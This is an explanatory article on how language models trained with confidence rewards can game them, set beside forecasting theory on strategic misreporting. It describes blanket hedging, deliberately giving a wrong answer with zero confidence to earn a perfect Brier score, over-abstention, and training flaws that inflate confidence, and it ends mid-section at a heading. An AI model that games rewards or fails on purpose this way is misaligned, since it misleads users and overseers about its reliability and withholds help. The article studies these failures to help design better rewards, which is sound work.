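# How language models can game confidence rewards by hedging and abstaining

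## Confidence rewards and the ways to game them

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question, a program scores the answer, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics, coding and factual questions, the score is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A confidence reward is a training reward that also depends on the confidence the model states, or on whether it abstains by answering "I don't know". Developers hope this will produce a model whose users can tell when to rely on it. But the model may learn easier ways to earn the reward, such as stating the same cautious confidence for every answer, making a real effort only on easy questions, or abstaining when it could have helped.

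### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Rewarding only correct answers can greatly improve a model's ability. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for correct final answers and a fixed output format, without constraining its reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But this kind of reward gives 0 to both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance.

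*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students in an exam that takes no marks off for errors. A blank always scores 0 in such an exam, while a bluff sometimes earns a mark. The list of possible answers is finite and includes a right one, so at least one answer has a chance above zero of being right. Giving that answer therefore has a positive expected score, however unsure the test-taker is. For example, someone with no idea of a stranger's birthday still expects 1/365 of a point from naming a date.

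The argument applies to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, as much as to training. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave a little. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the group's revised version in *Nature*, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything, with 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini is more accurate by this measure, but subtracting just a tenth of a point for each error puts GPT-5-mini ahead, with 13.9 points per hundred questions to o4-mini's 12.9.

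Guessing is optimal in theory, and *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) gives evidence that training leads models to do it in practice. The researchers trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding right answers and telling the models in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions, such as problems with a necessary number deleted. Training cut refusals by more than 80% in some cases, and the trained models refused between 0% and 16% of the time. Every training problem had an answer, so refusing had never earned a reward.

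### Two remedies

One remedy asks the model for a number along with its answer and rewards the number with a scoring rule. The usual choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, so the reward is the score with a minus sign. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected Brier score is

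p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model's choice of q affects only the term (q − p)², which is smallest at q = p. With a true chance of 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.5 or 0.9. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. The remaining term, p(1 − p), creates a problem because it is zero both for an answer that is certain to be right and for one that is certain to be wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a point for correctness to the Brier term.

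The other remedy keeps the answer in words and changes the price of silence. A right answer earns +1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −λ, where λ (lambda) is a penalty that the designer picks. A model whose answer has probability p of being right expects

p − λ(1 − p)

from giving it, and 0 from abstaining. Answering is better when p − λ(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p(1 + λ) > λ, or

p > λ/(1 + λ).

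This value is the abstention threshold, also called Chow's threshold after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for the 0.75 threshold as 2.) When the penalty λ is 0, the threshold is also 0, so the scoring again rewards bluffing.

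Exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues proposed them for evaluations that state the penalty in the question. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned the same payoffs into a training reward in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*.

A third family of methods rewards a model for its internal certainty, for example for concentrating its probability on one answer, without checking whether the answer is right. The model gets as much reward for becoming more certain of a wrong answer as of a right one, so training pushes it towards overconfidence rather than hedging or abstention.

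### Measuring confidence

Five measures recur in this literature.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and frequency of being right | Of 100 answers given 70% confidence, 70 are right |
| Brier score | Squared difference between stated confidence and outcome; lower is better | Confidence 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is right, 0.64 if wrong |
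| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by stated confidence | 50 answers at 0.9 with 80% right, and 50 at 0.6 with 40% right: gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, so ECE is 0.15 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random right answer carries higher confidence than a random wrong one, ties counting half | Right answers at 0.9 and 0.6, wrong ones at 0.7 and 0.6: 2.5 of 4 pairs, so 0.625 |
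| Coverage | Share of questions a model answers instead of abstaining | GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of SimpleQA, so coverage was 36.8% |

ECE, AUROC and accuracy on answered questions can each mislead when read alone. ECE is the easiest to satisfy with uninformative behaviour. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that gets every question wrong and states 0% confidence each time has an ECE of zero. AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, so a model whose confidence is always far too high can still score well. A model can raise its accuracy on answered questions by lowering its coverage, if it skips the questions it is worst at.

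An experiment by Damani and colleagues shows how one measure of confidence can improve while another worsens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a plain right-or-wrong reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and ECE improved from 0.53 to 0.37, an apparent gain in calibration. But AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which is chance level, and the Brier score was 0.37, equal to the share of wrong answers. A model that reports roughly 100% confidence on every answer would produce these figures. ECE improved because accuracy rose towards that constant confidence.

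### How training picks up a strategy

Many experiments on confidence rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares a model's answers to the same question. For each question, GRPO samples several answers and scores them. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in the standard version, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, the rewards contribute no update, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes.

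Suppose a model samples eight answers to a question it nearly always gets wrong. If all eight are wrong, a right-or-wrong reward scores each one 0, and the model learns nothing from them. If λ = 1 and one of the eight is instead "I don't know", the seven wrong answers score −1 and the abstention scores 0. Subtracting the average of −0.875 and dividing by the standard deviation gives the abstention about +2.6 and each wrong answer about −0.4. Training therefore strongly reinforces an abstention that happened to appear once in eight samples.

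In this literature, calling a model's hedging or abstention "strategic" may mean only that the reward favours that policy. The model need not have a plan, represent the reward, foresee the training update or intend to deceive anyone. The behaviour alone cannot show whether some models also do these things.

### Three suspected strategies

Blanket hedging means giving the same cautious confidence, or the same qualified answer, whatever the question. For example, a model might be right 95% of the time on the easy half of its questions and 25% of the time on the hard half, so 60% overall. It reports 60% confidence both when it names Canberra as the capital of Australia and when it gives an obscure chemist's birthday. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answer to check.

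Under the Brier score, this policy does worse than honest reporting but better than always claiming 100%. The model's average penalty per question would be 0.40 if it always claimed 100%, 0.24 if it always said 60%, and about 0.12 if it gave honest figures of 95% and 25%. Switching from a constant 100% to a constant 60% therefore achieves more than half of the possible improvement. Training could plausibly stall there, particularly if telling easy questions from hard ones is difficult to learn.

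A model can also shift its confidence or effort to easy items. Suppose it would get a hard question right 30% of the time. An honest attempt at 30% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.21. The reply "Unknown, confidence 0%" counts as wrong, but its confidence matches that outcome, so it scores 0, the best possible score. If the Brier score is the whole reward, the model does better by giving up on the question, and an honest attempt does as well only when the model is certain of the answer. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports replies of exactly this form late in training and calls the behaviour confidence reward hacking. It could also be called deliberate failure, though "deliberate" implies no more intention than "strategic" does. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA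 via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a milder form in long answers, where models learned to avoid false statements by including less information.

A model can also abstain selectively. For example, it may answer "I don't know" to a question that it would get right 80% of the time, although an error loses only 1 point and the threshold for answering is therefore 0.5. This is over-abstention, or declining to answer when answering would give a higher expected score under the stated rule.

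By that definition, over-abstention loses points, because answering would have earned 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average and abstaining earned nothing. A reward that follows the stated rule therefore cannot favour over-abstention, so something else must explain it. Perhaps the penalty for a wrong answer was 9 in training, while a penalty of 1 reflects the harm to users. Abstaining at 80% confidence would then have maximized the model's reward even though users would have been better served by an answer. Or perhaps the developer rewarded accuracy only on answered questions, so a model could score 100% by answering just the ten questions in a hundred that it was sure of.

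### When to call it gaming

Caution, gaming and malfunction can produce the same transcript. A behaviour counts as gaming only if it meets three conditions. First, it raises the reward. Second, usefulness falls, meaning that either the user gets fewer right answers than their tolerance for error would justify, or stated confidence no longer helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Third, the model could have done better by answering correctly or by reporting a more informative confidence.

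The last condition is the hardest to check, because we can't see the answer that an abstention replaced. The usual method is a forced-answer test, which makes a model answer the questions it declined. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty, it attempted nearly all of SimpleQA. Right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and wrong answers by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra attempts succeeded. For any penalty much above a tenth of a point, abstaining on those questions would have scored better on average. The abstentions therefore look like justified caution, even though the model originally answered only 36.8% of the questions, which might have suggested that it was avoiding hard ones.

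Wu and colleagues use the same comparison as a standard for training. Among the questions a model declines, the share it could have answered correctly should stay below the threshold. Because this share is an average, a model can meet the standard while declining a few questions it would have got right, as long as it also declines many hopeless ones.

If the reward does not rise, the more likely explanation is that training has gone wrong. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of chance events, with a proper scoring rule (the logarithmic score) as the reward. Models trained with GRPO became highly overconfident, while those trained with two other reinforcement learning algorithms on the same reward were well calibrated. The paper traces the difference to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which biases the updates.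 The overconfident models earned less reward than honest reports would have, so the fault lay in the algorithm, and a better scoring rule would not have fixed it.

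## Strategic forecasters and the limits of scoring rules

Meteorologists developed proper scoring rules in the 1950s to compare weather forecasters and give them a reason to report what they believed (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*). Economists and statisticians have since found many situations in which a forecaster still gains by misreporting. In some of these, forecasters hedge or skip questions, which developers worry that language models do too.

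### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A short calculation proves the formula given earlier for the expected Brier score, with p now standing for the forecaster's true probability for an event and q for the report. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The error q − Y is the sum of (q − p) and (p − Y), so its square is

(q − Y)² = (q − p)² + 2(q − p)(p − Y) + (p − Y)².

Averaging over the two outcomes removes the middle term, because Y equals p on average, and turns the last term into p(1 − p), the variance of Y. The expected score is therefore (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest only at q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

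The proof also shows how much reward a forecaster loses by misreporting its belief. A report that is off by 20 percentage points lowers the reward by 0.04 on average, but one that is off by 5 points lowers it by only 0.0025. Because the loss from a small misreport is so small, other incentives can easily outweigh it. Suppose, for example, that a grader favors confident answers and adds a bonus of 0.1 × q to the reward. The best report is then p + 0.05, so this small bonus inflates every report by 5 points (up to the limit of 100%).

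The proof assumes that the forecaster wants only the highest expected score, not another reward such as a prize for finishing first. It also assumes that the forecaster cannot choose the questions or affect the outcome.

Risk aversion breaks the first assumption. Suppose a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely will receive 1 − (q − Y)² dollars. An honest report pays 96 cents if the event happens and 36 cents if it doesn't. A risk-averse forecaster will accept a lower average payment to narrow that gap, and can narrow it by reporting closer to 50%. If the forecaster values money in proportion to its square root, a common model of risk aversion, the best report is about 74%. Witkowski and colleagues describe a known remedy, paying with a chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the prize then maximizes that chance, whatever their attitude to risk. Standard reinforcement learning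 maximizes average reward, so it doesn't create this motive for hedging.

A proper score also gives a forecaster only a limited incentive to gather information. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and research would move the belief to either 10% or 90%. The research would cut the expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.09. If the effort outweighs this 0.16 reduction, the best policy is to skip the research and honestly report 50%. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) points to a line of research that looks for the proper scoring rule that best rewards such effort.

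A Brier reward can improve how a language model gathers evidence when searching is part of its training. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train a model that searches a news archive before forecasting an event. They then had several models forecast from the articles this model had found and, separately, from those the untrained model had found. Every model forecast better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016 on a multi-outcome version of the Brier score. Better judgement of the same articles improved the score more, by about 0.06. OpenForecaster, an earlier model trained on articles its developers had supplied, made fewer tool calls per forecast than the untrained model (8.3 against 12.4).

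### Contests

Most forecasting competitions give prizes only to the top-ranked entrants, which can reward exaggeration. Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two contestants and one event. One contestant believes the event is 80% likely and expects the rival to report 90%. By that contestant's own estimate, an honest report has a 20% chance of winning, because it wins only if the event doesn't happen. A report of 95% wins if the event does happen, so exaggerating raises the chance to 80%. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a data science competition platform, described modelling both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searching for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a deterministic rule can make honesty strictly optimal.

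Many people in the field assumed the problem would fade as the number of events grew. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) simulated a forecaster who knew the true probabilities and competed against 30 others on five questions. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the forecasts. With about ten questions, distorting one forecast helped much less.

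However, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that the general assumption is false. In their example, one contestant knows the true probability of every event, and the others, who know nothing, report 50% each time. The informed contestant can gain by hedging, however many events there are.

To see why, suppose there are ten events. The informed contestant, the leader, knows which outcome of each event is 80% likely, and the only rival always reports 50%. The rival's total Brier penalty is 2.5 whatever happens. If the leader gives each likely outcome a probability r, the leader's total is below 2.5 when the share of events that go the likely way exceeds (r + 0.5)/2.

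| Leader's report | Average penalty per event | Likely outcomes needed to win | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 0.160 | 7 of 10 | 87.9% |
| 65% (hedged) | 0.183 | 6 of 10 | 96.7% |

Hedging worsens the leader's expected score, but the score is still far better than the rival's 0.25 per event. The leader gives up part of a comfortable expected lead and in return can stay ahead through a worse run of luck.

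Monroe and colleagues generalize this result. When there are enough events and all contestants report close to their beliefs, a leader who moves to the midpoint between the true probability and 50% does at least as well on every possible sequence of outcomes and strictly better on some. So there is no equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone) in which everyone is nearly honest. Adding events doesn't create one, but it does reduce how much the leader can gain by hedging. With 100 events in the example above, an honest leader would lose fewer than one contest in a thousand.

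Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will be approximately honest if they are closely matched and each is uncertain enough about the outcomes and about what the other will report. A single event then changes the total score only slightly compared with the overall uncertainty. Over such a small range, the chance of winning rises almost linearly with the score on that event, so maximizing one nearly maximizes the other. The deviation from honesty shrinks roughly as the inverse fourth root of the number of events. But this holds only while the contest stays close, and if one contestant is even slightly more skilled, enough events will open up a clear lead. With more contestants, the researchers expect good forecasters to exaggerate, because each has to beat the best of the others.

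Witkowski and colleagues restore the incentive to report honestly by using a lottery. Each of n contestants starts with a 1/n chance of winning. The organizer then adds 1/n times the difference between the contestant's score and the average score of the others, with all scores between 0 and 1. A contestant's report affects only their own score, so honest reporting is still the best strategy. Dividing each score by the total of all scores would also give valid probabilities, but it would break this incentive. The total differs between outcomes, so the same score would give a higher chance of winning under one outcome than under the other.

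### Choosing the questions

A forecaster with a good average score can protect it by skipping uncertain questions. Sempere and Lawsen consider a platform that ranks people by their average Brier score over the questions they choose to answer. An honest forecast on an event with probability p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p). Someone whose average is 0.09 should therefore skip every event with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know the probability exactly. A forecast between 30% and 70% would worsen their average whatever happened, because even the better outcome carries a penalty above 0.09. Their forecasts on the remaining questions can be honest, so checking their calibration would not reveal the problem.

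Other ways of adding up the scores encourage people to answer everything. Suppose a platform subtracts the crowd's average penalty from each forecaster's penalty and then sums the differences over all questions. Someone who knows nothing about a question then does better by copying the crowd's average forecast than by leaving the question blank. If two other people forecast 40% and 80% and the event happens, their penalties are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. The copied forecast of 60% gets a penalty of only 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, the copier's penalty is also 0.04 below the average.

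A small error in how a platform applies a proper score can have much larger effects. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open. When a question closed early, the short period before it closed counted as the whole life of the question. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of an event with a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, the question stays open for the rest of the year, and the forecaster can safely switch to 0%. The first forecast determines the entire score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it otherwise. The expected penalty is

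0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²,

which is lowest at q = 74%. A forecaster who believes 10% can cut the expected penalty from 0.081 to 0.026 by reporting 74%.

Forecasts on the site were broadly consistent with this incentive. In the early weeks, the consensus probability that Thailand's prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha, would leave office by April 2021 was too high. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone exaggerated deliberately. People may treat their scores as feedback and adjust to a flawed rule without noticing the flaw.

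### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of high inflation may lead people to buy early, which pushes prices up. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this by assuming that a report of q changes the event's probability from p to αq + (1 − α)p, where α measures the forecast's influence. Chan proves that honest reporting is not optimal under any strictly proper scoring rule unless α is 0 or p is 0%, 50% or 100%. A small departure from the honest report loses almost no accuracy, but it can make the event more predictable, which improves the expected score.

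For the Brier score, with no penalty for lying and α below one half, Chan's formula for the best report simplifies to

q = p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α),

with any result above 100% or below 0% cut off at the limit. If p is 70% and α is 0.2, the best report is about 77%. If α is 0.4, it is 100%. That report raises the event's true probability to 82% and cuts the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.18.

Scoring rules can also reward hedging when a forecast influences the outcome. If an election forecast makes one candidate look certain to win, that candidate's supporters may stay at home, making the result less certain. In Chan's model, confident forecasts pull the probability towards 50%, and the reports that score best are more moderate than the true probability.

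Chan proposes paying forecasters a constant amount and penalizing them when an audit shows that they misreported. The forecaster then earns no more when outcomes are easier to predict. But the auditor needs an independent way to detect dishonest reports, and Chan notes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

### Calibration without information

Calibration is a weaker requirement than a good Brier score. The difference shows up when the Brier score is split into three parts, a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. Group the forecasts by the stated probability. Suppose a group has stated probability f and the event happens in a share o of its cases. By the same algebra as in the proof above, the group's average penalty is (f − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaging over all groups, weighted by size, gives

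Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average of (f − o)², so it measures miscalibration, and lower is better. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's frequency o and the overall frequency, or base rate. It measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and higher is better. Uncertainty is the base rate times (1 − base rate), and the forecaster cannot change it.

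The earlier example of a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 25% of the time on an equal number of hard ones has a base rate of 60%. Four ways of reporting confidence give these results:

| Stated confidence | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on everything | 0.160 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.400 |
| 60% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
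| 85% on easy, 35% on hard | 0.010 | 0.123 | 0.240 | 0.128 |
| 95% on easy, 25% on hard | 0 | 0.123 | 0.240 | 0.118 |

Always reporting the base rate, here 60%, gives perfect calibration but no information. The reports of 85% and 35% are too cautious at both ends, so they fail a strict calibration test, but they are nearly as useful as the honest reports and much more useful than a constant 60%. A developer who selects models by calibration alone would still choose the constant 60%.

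### Passing a calibration test in ignorance

A forecaster who sees outcomes as they arrive can be calibrated without knowing the base rate. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) review a theorem they first published in 1998. In their setting, a forecaster gives a probability of rain each day and then learns whether it rained. The forecaster can be almost perfectly calibrated in the long run, on any sequence of weather, by choosing forecasts at random according to a rule that uses only past forecasts and outcomes. This holds even against an opponent who chooses the weather knowing the rule and all past forecasts and outcomes.

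The forecaster must randomize, because an opponent who could predict each forecast exactly could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then miss by at least 50 percentage points.

Foster and Vohra's proof treats the test as a game over a fixed number of days. The opponent picks a sequence of wet and dry days. The forecaster picks a rule for choosing among a limited set of probabilities, such as whole percentages. The opponent tries to maximize the forecaster's loss, which is the reliability term of the Brier score.

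First suppose the opponent has to announce a strategy in advance. If the strategy involves coin tosses, the opponent announces the odds but not the results. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day and report it, rounded to the nearest allowed value. Over enough days, luck averages out and only the small rounding error remains, so the forecaster can achieve a low loss against any announced strategy.

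In a finite game where one side's loss is the other's gain and both can randomize, the minimax theorem shows that moving second is no advantage. So even though the forecaster doesn't hear an announcement, it must have a single randomized strategy that guarantees the same low loss against every sequence.

The economist Alvaro Sandroni extended the result beyond calibration. He showed that if a test reaches a verdict after a finite number of days and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass it with high probability. The difficulty of the calculation provides some protection, however. Fortnow and Vohra constructed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer. Foster and Vohra note that proper scores are still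 good for comparing two forecasters. These scores cannot provide a pass mark, because the best achievable score depends on how unpredictable the weather is.

### Calibration measures that reward honesty

Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities may look better calibrated by lying. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with repeated blocks of three events. The first event in each block is a fair coin toss, the second never happens, and the third always happens. An honest forecaster reports 50%, 0% and 100%. The tosses will rarely land heads exactly half the time, so the honest forecaster will usually have some calibration error.

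A strategic forecaster can remove it. If the coin comes up heads, the forecaster also reports 50% for the second event, which is certain not to happen. If it comes up tails, the forecaster reports 50% for the third event, which is certain to happen. Each block now contains two reports of 50%, and exactly one of those two events happens, so calibration is perfect. But the total Brier penalty per block doubles from 0.25 to 0.50.

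Haghtalab and colleagues call a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the probabilities minimizes the expected error by reporting them. None of the established measures they examined, including expected calibration error (ECE), came close to being truthful. Proper scores are truthful, but they aren't calibration measures in the usual sense because they don't approach zero for every perfectly calibrated forecaster. One who predicts fair coin flips has an average Brier score of 0.25, however many flips there are. The researchers propose calculating calibration error on a random subset of the events. The forecaster can't tell which past errors will count, so it has little reason to offset them. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable.

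A measure built from proper scores does not guarantee truthfulness either. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) discusses U-calibration, which takes the worst case over all proper scoring rules. Honesty is optimal under each rule separately but not under the worst case. For some sequences, an honest forecaster's total error grows with the square root of the number of events, while a strategic forecaster's stays bounded.

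The problem also exists when the forecaster submits all the forecasts at once and can't react to outcomes, which is closer to how developers test language models. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that replacing every forecast in a set with the set's average never increases the error, whatever the outcomes, under any calibration measure known before the paper's own. In one of its examples, the true probabilities are all different and spread between 1/3 and 2/3. Each honest forecast forms its own group, with an outcome frequency of either 0 or 1, so ECE is at least 1/3. Reporting 50% every time brings ECE close to zero on a large sample.

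The solution splits the forecasts into a low and a high group at a random threshold. It adds up the errors within each group, squares the two sums and averages the result over all thresholds. This measure is perfectly truthful because luck contributes the same expected amount however the forecasts divide the questions, so a forecaster can reduce the expected error only by removing bias.

The measure still gives little reward for information. If a tester draws 100 questions at random from the half-easy, half-hard mixture above, the expected error is about 0.0012 for honest reports and 0.0024 for a constant 60%, after dividing by the square of the number of questions, as the definition requires. Honest reports have the lower error, but both errors shrink towards zero as the tester adds questions, because both forecasters are calibrated. The gap in Brier score stays at about 0.12 for any number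 of questions.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters can be perfectly truthful. Suppose 20 fair coins all land tails and 20 certain events follow. After the coin flips, an honest forecaster has 20 reports of 50% with no successes. Reporting 50% for the certain events too would make the record look perfectly calibrated, so a measure that rewards calibrated records will usually favour the lie. But this run of tails happens only about once in a million tries, and the researchers also construct measures under which the possible gain from lying is exponentially small.

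### From forecasters to trained models

A language model in training changes through many small updates rather than by solving for the best report. Whether they lead to honest confidence depends on the scoring rule and on how the training procedure turns scores into updates.

Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to an answer that has a 70% chance of being right. Under the Brier score, a small increase in confidence improves the score at a rate of 0.6 if the answer is right and worsens it at a rate of 1.4 if it is wrong. Weighted by their probabilities, these effects cancel: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3 × 1.4. On average, training therefore leaves the honest report of 70% unchanged.

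Standard GRPO upsets this balance because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If the sampled reports are close together, the spread of their rewards is proportional to the same rates, 0.6 or 1.4, so the division cancels them. Each right answer then pushes the confidence up as much as each wrong answer pushes it down. Since 70% of the answers are right, the confidence keeps climbing towards 100%.

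Experiments match this prediction. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* includes a toy task with 20 categories of yes-or-no question, each with its own true probability, and uses the logarithmic score as the reward. Standard GRPO drove the forecasts to the lowest or highest allowed value, 1% or 99%, while the version without the division learned the true probabilities. ECE was 0.24 with the division and 0.002 without it, but accuracy was the same. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern with both the Brier and the logarithmic score when they trained a much larger model to forecast news events. The division mainly harmed the reliability term and left resolution largely intact. Ye and colleagues also show that with more than two possible outcomes, the same fault could in principle make forecasts too cautious. A model might therefore hedge because of a flaw in the algorithm, even when its reward is proper.

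Results about contests apply to GRPO less often than its group comparisons might suggest. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note that if each answer's reward depends only on that answer, subtracting the group average doesn't change the direction of the expected update. Subtracting rivals' scores preserves honesty in Witkowski and colleagues' lottery for the same reason. A Brier reward for each answer therefore doesn't create a contest.

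A contest does arise if the reward for one answer depends on the others in its group. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human answers to opinion surveys, with a reward that fell when two sampled answers matched. With two samples per question, GRPO made the model give the majority answer almost every time. The squared distance between the model's answers and the human distribution rose from 0.20 to 0.49, while a corrected method reduced it to 0.08. The model's shift toward the majority answer resembles the exaggeration seen in small contests. The hedging that Monroe and colleagues describe requires one contestant to be far ahead, which is unlikely when all of them are samples from the same model. Developers competing on a leaderboard could hedge this way, but with thousands of questions a clear leader would gain almost nothing from it.

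The results on question choice also apply when a model can abstain, because the reward for abstaining determines which questions are worth answering. Whether the results on influence apply depends on the training data. If a model forecasts events that have already happened, as in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, its reports cannot change the outcomes, so training cannot reward it for trying. But a model that predicts whether its own answer is correct directly controls the outcome, so it can fail deliberately.

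A language model can use only some of the tricks for passing calibration tests. Foster and Vohra's forecaster and the strategic forecaster in the coin example both react to each outcome before making the next forecast. A model with fixed weights that answers separate test questions gets no such feedback, so it can't use either method. It can still report the base rate, because it can learn roughly how often it is right from training on many scored answers. A reward based on calibration across a batch of answers would give the model little or no reason to learn anything more. The Brier score does reward the model for telling easy questions from hard ones, but training can reinforce this only if the model's sampled reports already vary with difficulty.

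## Reward formulas when the model controls both answer and confidence

Because a language model chooses the answer it rates, it can earn a perfect Brier score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it. A proper scoring rule makes honest confidence the best policy for whichever answer the model gives, but it does not ensure that the model gives its best answer. The reward must therefore also include a large enough bonus for correct answers.

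### What an honest attempt is worth

Tan and colleagues write a confidence reward as two functions. A right answer with stated confidence c earns f(c), and a wrong one earns g(c). If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

E(c, p) = p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c).

Under a proper rule, the best report is c = p. A model that tries its best and reports honestly therefore earns, on average,

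V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p).

The alternative is deliberate failure with confidence zero, which earns g(0). Failure pays whenever g(0) is greater than V(p).

For the Brier score alone, f(c) = −(1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². The average penalty for an honest report is p(1 − p), as derived earlier, so

V(p) = −p(1 − p).

The combined reward of Damani and colleagues adds one point for a right answer. This adds p to the average, so

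V(p) = p − p(1 − p) = p².

A designer who cares a great deal about calibration might keep the one point and double the Brier term. That gives

V(p) = p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1).

The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, gives ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. With a point for correctness,

V(p) = p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) = p − H(p).

Here H(p) is the entropy of p, which measures uncertainty. It is zero when the outcome is certain and highest at p = 0.5, where it is about 0.693 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms).

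A model that deliberately fails earns 0 under all four rewards. The table compares this with an honest attempt at a question the model would get right 40% of the time.

| Reward | Right answer, f(c) | Wrong answer, g(c) | Honest attempt, V(p) | V(0.4) | Failure pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier alone | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −p(1 − p) | −0.24 | for any p between 0 and 1 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | p² | 0.16 | never |
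| Correctness plus doubled Brier | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | p(2p − 1) | −0.08 | below p = 0.5 |
| Correctness plus log score | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | p − H(p) | −0.273 | below p ≈ 0.648 |

Under three of the four rewards, including two that give a full point for a right answer, the model can score higher by failing on purpose than by trying. If an attempt has a 40% chance of success, honestly reporting that confidence brings a penalty that a sure failure avoids. Trying scores higher only if the chance of earning the point for correctness outweighs that penalty.

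The thresholds in the last column come from setting V(p) equal to zero. For the doubled Brier term, V(p) = p(2p − 1), which is positive only when p is above 0.5. For the log score, the break-even point is where p equals its own entropy, at about 0.648. V is 0.089 at p = 0.7 but −0.073 at p = 0.6, so a model that would be right six times in ten still earns more under this reward by giving up.

### Why failure may not appear at once

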